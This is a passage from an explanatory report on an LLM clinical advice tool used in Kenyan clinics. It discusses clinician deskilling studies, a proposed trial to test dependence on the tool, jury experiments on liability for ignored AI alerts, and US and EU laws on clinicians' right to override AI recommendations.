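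Clinicians can also learn mistakes from the advice. Survey respondents at Penda asked for more current guidelines on treating pregnant women, and for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. A clinician who learns an outdated treatment from the model may keep using it when the tool is off. Clinicians can also learn mistakes from green ticks, because some appear beside a wrong diagnosis. The started-red rate can't detect this problem, because it falls whenever clinicians come to agree with the model, whether or not the model is right.

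### How people use the help

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that how well people perform after losing access to an LLM depends on how they used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then worked on three more problems without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who never had it, and they skipped more problems (20% against 11%).

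Liu and colleagues' exclusion rule probably made the gap look too large. They left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that threshold by copying answers. In the second experiment they used an initial unaided test instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

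The remaining harm was concentrated among participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the results are a poor guide to months of clinical work.

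AI Consult should be better for learning than a tool that gives answers on demand, because it gives feedback on the clinician's own attempt. But a red alert also suggests an action, and a clinician with patients waiting can copy it without working out why. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about how they are learning, on participants practising fractions with an LLM. They relied on the LLM for fewer answers and did better in a later test without it. A clinic could try something similar by asking clinicians to explain a few of their corrected decisions at the end of a shift, when no patients are waiting.

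### A trial that could tell learning from dependence

The invented error rates below show why comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who do not cannot settle the question.

| | Never had the tool | Tool on | Tool withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians learn | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| The tool helps but teaches nothing | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Clinicians become dependent | 30% | 24% | 34% |

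The first two columns are the same in every row. Only the third differs, and measuring it requires taking the tool away. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. A crossover has a drawback here, because clinicians who have learned something in the first period take it with them into the second. A comparison group that does not get the tool until the end would avoid this:

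1. Run the tool in shadow mode for all clinicians for two weeks and score their unaided decisions.
2. Randomly choose half of them to receive alerts for six months, and keep the rest in shadow mode.
3. Switch the alerts off for everyone for two weeks and score unaided decisions again.

If clinicians who had the alerts make fewer errors after the alerts are withdrawn than clinicians who never had them, they have learned, and if they make more, they have become dependent. Comparing errors in the first and last days of the withdrawal would help to distinguish a lapsed habit from a loss of skill, since a clinician who had only stopped checking carefully should recover quickly.

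The scoring should not rely on the record alone, because notes can improve without any improvement in care. Actors could visit the clinics as patients with scripted conditions and report what the clinician asked and examined, which would also put no real patient at risk. During real visits, a supervisor could watch the hidden red alerts and step in if one suggested an emergency. This precaution seems necessary after the death in the shadow-mode group.

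The trial would need to be large. With 50 clinicians in each group and 40 scored visits per clinician, a rough calculation suggests that it could reliably detect a difference in diagnostic errors only if it were at least about six percentage points, assuming modest differences between clinicians. That is as large as the tool's entire measured effect on diagnosis in 2025. Detecting a smaller effect would require more scored visits or more clinics. Most of Penda's clinicians have already used the tool, so a network about to introduce one would be a better place for the trial.

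Penda may already have run a small test of withdrawing the advice by accident. About half of the control group in the later trial had probably lost continuous advice only days before the trial began. Researchers could compare these clinicians' ratings with those of control clinicians who had never had it. Each group would have only about 25 clinicians, and many had used the on-request version, but the comparison would take almost no effort.

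### What hospitals are doing

In a US survey from June 2026 cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) reports that daily AI use among doctors rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. It also reports that 77% of clinicians said they double-check AI answers against original sources or trusted databases. That should help them catch errors, but they are still checking an answer rather than reaching one themselves.

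*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, puts every AI tool through a scrutiny framework before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). It is too early to say whether such measures work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

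Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a discussion of this at a conference in New York. Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain, and said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

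Chehade's example is a fair argument against preserving every old skill, but it holds only if the technology is available when the surgeon needs it. The first version of Penda's tool sometimes failed when the internet went down, and no version can listen to a child's heart. The most important skills for a clinic like Penda to keep are therefore taking a history, examining a patient and recognising an emergency.

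Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a colonoscopy AI for three months, found no improvement in detection and stopped using it. The unit also measures each endoscopist's detection rate and inspection time, and helps those with low rates to improve. A clinic that keeps its AI could similarly measure how well its clinicians perform without it by giving each of them a few simulated patients every year with the tool switched off.

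## Who answers for following or overriding the advice?

AI Consult leaves the final decision to the clinician, who usually has to answer for it if the patient comes to harm. In a US negligence case, the court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Neither following the software nor using one's own judgement is a complete defence. A patient can therefore sue if the clinician should have rejected bad advice but followed it, or should have followed good advice but didn't.

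Clinicians had the same problem with advice from colleagues, but continuous advice leaves better evidence. AI Consult logs every red alert and makes the clinician acknowledge it, while a colleague's warning in a corridor may be forgotten. The log does not include what the clinician saw in the room or why they disagreed, unless they wrote it down. In court, the log could make it look as if the clinician had read a warning and ignored it, even if they had dismissed it unread or had a good reason to override it.

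Penda's clinicians work under Kenyan law, while the experiments and most of the legislation below are American. These sources show what a law on overrides has to settle, but not how a Kenyan court would treat a clinical officer.

### How jurors might see an ignored alert

Two experiments suggest that jurors would judge a clinician more harshly for ignoring an AI warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. When an AI system had also missed the abnormality, 50.0% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 63.5% in the cancer case. When the AI had found it, 72.9% and 78.7% did.

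A radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI also missed did not have a clearly stronger defence than one who missed it without AI. If the same is true of AI Consult, a red alert could hurt a clinician's defence more than a green tick would help it.

Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, most clearly in the brain bleed case. A clinician in a setting like Penda's could point out that physicians found a diagnostic error in fewer than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, and that more than a third of all visits had at least one red alert. A jury that knew this might see the alert as a routine prompt.

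In the other experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults each read one of four accounts of a physician whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged a physician who followed advice to give standard care more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar advantage.

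Participants in both studies read short accounts and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end without a jury. But lawyers settle cases partly based on what they expect a jury to think, and clinicians may act on the same expectation, so a clinician who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow a red alert they believe is wrong.

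### A federal bill on overrides

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) is a U.S. Senate bill that would protect clinicians from their employers when they reject an AI system's advice. Senator Edward Markey introduced it on 9 October 2025. In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), his office argues that clinicians are often unable to override AI decisions or "can face sanctions for doing so", but gives no figures for how often this happens.

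The bill covers software that uses models or clinical guidelines to produce a recommendation or evaluation, which would include a tool like AI Consult. Employers that use such software would have to:

- make sure that its output does not replace a clinician's independent judgement
- let clinicians override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law
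- train clinicians in how to override it, when to do so and what its limitations are
- consult a committee that has at least as many non-managers as managers, includes any union or other authorised representative of the clinicians, and meets at least every three months
- prohibit the sharing of override data about a particular clinician, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify.

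Under the bill, employers could not punish a clinician for an override that meets these conditions. Punishment includes dismissal, a poor performance review, a heavier schedule, a missed promotion and the loss of a training opportunity. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations, and the clinician could sue.

The bill gives clinicians no defence against a malpractice or negligence claim over an override, and its limit on sharing override data does not apply in such a case. The patient's lawyer could therefore use a log that a manager might be unable to see.

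This division is reasonable in principle, because a patient injured by a careless override should be able to prove it. But it solves only half of the clinician's original problem. The employer could not punish the override, but a jury could still treat the red alert as a warning the clinician ignored.

LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists three sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the bill went to the Senate health committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

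### A US clinic that ranks its clinicians

Suppose a US clinic network copied Penda's campaign and ranked its clinicians by left-in-red rate, the share of visits that end with a red response. The bill defines override data to include any data on "adherence to or deviation from" the system's outputs, so it covers this rate. The table shows one way the bill could apply, though a court could read some provisions differently.

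| What the managers do | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Send each clinician's rate to the branch manager | Prohibited, because the data identify the clinician |
| Show clinicians only their own rate | Unclear, because the bill does not define "sharing" |
| Circulate the average rate of a clinic with six clinicians | Probably prohibited, because everyone knows who works there |
| Calculate how often clinicians across the network override each type of alert | Permitted, because the managers are reviewing the software |
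| Count a high rate against a clinician in an annual review | Prohibited if the rate reflects overrides the clinician thought appropriate |
| Pay a bonus for clearing red alerts | Probably prohibited, because clinicians who override would lose pay |
| Discipline a clinician whose care was poor | Permitted if the reason is the care and not the override |

The committee would give clinicians a regular place to dispute alerts. For example, if the software kept returning red for a test that the clinic could not do, clinicians could complain to the committee, and the employer would have to review the complaint. The employer would not have to change the prompt, because the committee only advises.

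The bill would protect an override if the clinician judged it appropriate for the patient at the time, even if most of that clinician's overrides were wrong. It may not protect a clinician who clicked through alerts without reading them, since an override means "making a decision contrary to" the output, but an employer would find it hard to prove that the clinician had not read an alert.

An employer could still identify a clinician whose overrides are mostly wrong by having physicians rate a sample of that clinician's records without seeing the alerts. This would take longer than calculating a left-in-red rate, but it would be fairer.

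The data limit goes too far in one respect, because it has exceptions for informing a patient about a decision and for legal proceedings but none for quality assurance or safety reviews. After an infant died during Penda's 2025 study, reviewers tried to find out whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. A US clinic might be unable to share that information among its own reviewers unless the case had become a legal matter. It would also struggle to coach a clinician who regularly missed urgent warnings. An exception for confidential review by clinical colleagues, with a ban on using the results for pay or dismissal, would deal with both problems and still prevent the ranking.

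### California's attempt to share the blame

California came closer to passing a law on overrides with AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026 after hearing from healthcare workers whose managers expected them to follow AI output. In the Capitol Weekly article *AB 2575*, she describes a "double bind" in which workers get the blame if they follow a wrong recommendation and risk retaliation if they override it.

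The legislature amended the bill nine times. The April version would have required clinics to give staff detailed information about each AI tool, usually 90 days before introducing it, and banned employers from using technology to replace or limit professional judgement (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). The final text dropped both provisions and had two main parts, one on employment and one on liability (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

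The employment part barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" an override of the software's output or reliance on it. The federal bill covers only overrides, while the California provision would also have given some protection to a clinician who followed a bad red alert.

The word "solely" also narrowed the protection, because an employer with any other genuine reason could still punish the clinician. Under the federal bill, a clinician would need to show only that the override contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then have to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override.

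In liability law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm, so that whoever made the earlier mistake is no longer liable. If a model recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and a clinician prescribes it to a pregnant patient who is then harmed, the developer might argue that the clinician should have rejected the advice and that this failure was a superseding cause.

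AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that the clinician was entirely to blame. An existing Californian rule already prevents such defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The developer could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. A jury might have assigned 70% to the developer and 30% to the clinician, but the developer could not have escaped all fault by pointing to the missing override. The developer could also have shown that it took reasonable precautions, such as warning the clinic about the system's limitations. The bar did not apply to malpractice cases against the clinicians who provided the care, so it did not change their defences.

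The bill would have helped less with errors that AI Consult fails to flag. If a clinician enters a wrong diagnosis and the model returns green, the clinician made the mistake before the software gave any advice. The patient's lawyer would have to show that a warning would probably have changed the decision, which is harder than showing that a bad recommendation led to a bad prescription.

### The arguments over AB 2575

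The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. The nurses' association argues in its fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), that clinicians need to be free to use their judgement without retaliation, and that developers and clinics should be responsible for harm. Carmen Comsti, the association's government relations director, told Capitol Weekly that nurses already have a duty to speak up when they think something will not benefit a patient. An employer that punished a nurse for overriding the software could therefore be punishing her for fulfilling that duty.

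A coalition that included associations of hospitals, physicians, technology companies and businesses told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would overwhelm clinicians with disclosures, create perverse liability incentives and "impair clinical quality oversight". Three technology and legal groups objected that the bill's definitions could cover note-taking and scheduling software. The later amendments addressed most of the complaints about disclosure and scope, but not those about liability and oversight.

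The final version of AB 2575 would have prohibited punishing a worker for an override alone, whatever the outcome. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, and an employer could have disciplined a nurse for failing to do so. The California Hospital Association's reading of the bill was only partly right. David Simon of the association took it to mean that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". After the veto, the association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still described the bill as prohibiting a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

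However, an employer could not have written a procedure requiring staff to accept the software's output, because the bill expressly excluded such a policy from the duties an employer could rely on. A clinic could have required nurses to record every child's respiratory rate, but not to follow every red alert.

Both houses passed the bill on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner handle workers' retaliation complaints, because the office lacks the expertise to decide the questions about clinical standards they would raise. The veto message did not discuss the liability part, so his view of it is unknown.

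The bill's drafters anticipated this problem. The Commissioner would have had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care, and labour agencies often have to work out an employer's motive. Still, nearly every employer in such a case would reply that the override was bad care, and the Commissioner would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason without some idea of whether it was true. The objection has some force, but a panel of clinicians could have advised the Commissioner. It also does not apply to the liability part of the bill, which the courts would have handled.

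Cost may also have counted against the bill. Capitol Weekly reported that the Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $3 million to $7 million a year on it. The governor had also vetoed an earlier California bill on health technology and workers' rights in September 2022, according to LegiScan's *CA AB858* (2022).

### What California passed instead

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day of the veto. It requires clinics and other health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can exercise independent professional judgement when AI informs their care (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). On California's usual timetable, the law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The hospital association, which had opposed AB 2575, was neutral on the amended version of AB 1979 (California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, 2026).

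A clinic that punished every override would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps. But the new law doesn't prohibit retaliation, limit the use of override data, or give clinicians a complaints procedure. The professional licensing boards are mainly responsible for enforcement, and their powers cover licensed individuals and unlicensed practice. A clinician who came last in a left-in-red ranking could cite a principle but would have no obvious way to enforce it against an employer.

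AB 1979 also bans facilities from using AI to supervise unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a licence. A Californian equivalent of AI Consult would not break this rule if its users had licences, but a clinic could not use "lightweight supervision" by software to let unlicensed assistants do a clinician's work.

The Massachusetts Legislature's bill S.1534, *An Act to protect the independence of clinical decision making* (2025), takes a broader approach and does not mention AI. It would bar employers from controlling the clinical decisions of physicians and some advanced nurses through discipline, threats or "excessive pressure". It would also bar them from setting up the medical record in a way that prohibits or significantly limits a clinician's choice of orders.

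A red pop-up that the clinician can acknowledge and dismiss would probably be lawful under this bill. A hard stop might not be, even for a dangerous drug combination, and a public ranking could count as excessive pressure. An advantage of the bill is that an employer could not avoid it by replacing an LLM with another way of applying the same pressure. However, the Massachusetts Legislature attached the bill to a study order on 30 April 2026, which usually ends a bill's progress for that session.

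### Where the professions stand

Nurses' unions have campaigned hardest for a right to override AI advice. National Nurses United endorsed the federal bill, and its president, Mary Turner, said that nurses' clinical expertise "cannot and should not be automated". The American Federation of Teachers, which also represents health workers, endorsed it too. Its president, Randi Weingarten, accepts that AI can reduce paperwork but does not want employers to use it to fill staff shortages.

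The American Medical Association also wants physicians to stay in charge, but California physicians' groups, including the California Medical Association and the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists, opposed AB 2575. They could support human judgement and still object to this bill, especially the April version they saw, which had long disclosure requirements.

The groups' interests may differ too. Most nurses have an employer who can discipline them. Many physicians own or run the practices that choose the software, and the April version of the bill could have taken a defence away from them as well as from developers, because it did not yet include the exception for clinicians who provided the care.

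Sarah Rahman, a physician and chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, told Capitol Weekly that she agreed with the bill's intent but feared that treating low-risk and high-risk tools alike would create too much administrative work. A tool that gives continuous advice is hard to classify as low-risk or high-risk, because it comments on both missing measurements and possible cases of meningitis.

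### Regulators assume that the clinician can check

In the United States, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review its advice independently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

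The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The new guidance is more permissive towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The independent review condition remains because it is in the statute.

A US version of AI Consult could arguably meet that condition, because it gives a reason with each concern and the clinician can compare that reason with the record. However, an LLM's stated reason may not be what produced the colour. A clinician can check whether the notes support a suspected kidney infection, but can't check why the model returned red for this patient and yellow for a similar one.

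The FDA is also wary of software for time-critical decisions, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency is concerned with emergencies, but a clinician with a full waiting room can have just as little time to review an alert about a patient who is not urgently ill.

This exemption lets a developer avoid device regulation because a clinician can check the advice. If a patient is harmed, the developer can then argue in court that the clinician was at fault for not checking it. AB 2575 would have limited that argument in California. Without such a rule, developers have less reason to find out whether clinicians can realistically check the advice.

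The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on developers. Under Article 14, they must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Organisations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law, which makes it high-risk under the Act.

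When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to take effect for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, they do not yet bind clinics. Once they do, a left-in-red ranking could be hard to reconcile with them, because staff who expect each override to lower their rank may have less authority in practice than the Act requires.

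### Overriding an alert with ten minutes per patient

Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves 10 to 12 minutes for each. At that rate, a clinician would see 40 to 48 patients in an eight-hour day. If 35% to 45% of visits had a red alert, as in the 2025 study, the clinician would have to deal with alerts in about 14 to 22 visits a day.

Deciding whether to dismiss an alert takes longer than the second needed to dismiss it. The clinician has to read the reason for the alert, compare it with what the patient said and perhaps repeat part of the examination. If they might have to defend an override in court, they would also need to write down why they disagreed. If all this took two minutes per visit, it would add roughly 30 to 45 minutes to the day, enough time to see about two to four patients.

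A clinician who changes a prescription as the model suggests clears the alert and has nothing left to explain. One who disagrees must either spend time justifying the decision or leave an unexplained red alert in the log. Following the advice can also take time, especially if it calls for another test. A hurried clinician therefore has a reason to accept doubtful advice when doing so is quick, and to dismiss useful advice when following it is slow. A right to override the advice does little to change either incentive.

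None of the American measures guarantees time to consider an alert. The federal bill's requirement of a timely override obliges employers to let clinicians override promptly, but not to give them time to think. S.1534 comes closest, because it would stop employers from using discipline or excessive pressure to control how long the clinicians it covers spend with patients, but it would not shorten the queue at an understaffed clinic.

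A clinic can make the right easier to use by requiring answers to fewer alerts. Removing those that clinicians nearly always override for good reason would save time without a change in the law. For the serious alerts that remain, the clinic could ask for a few words instead of a full justification. A note such as "neck supple, feeding well, mother will return tonight" takes perhaps fifteen seconds to type. The next clinician can see from it what to check, and if the child gets worse, it will be better evidence of careful judgement than an explanation the clinician writes afterwards.
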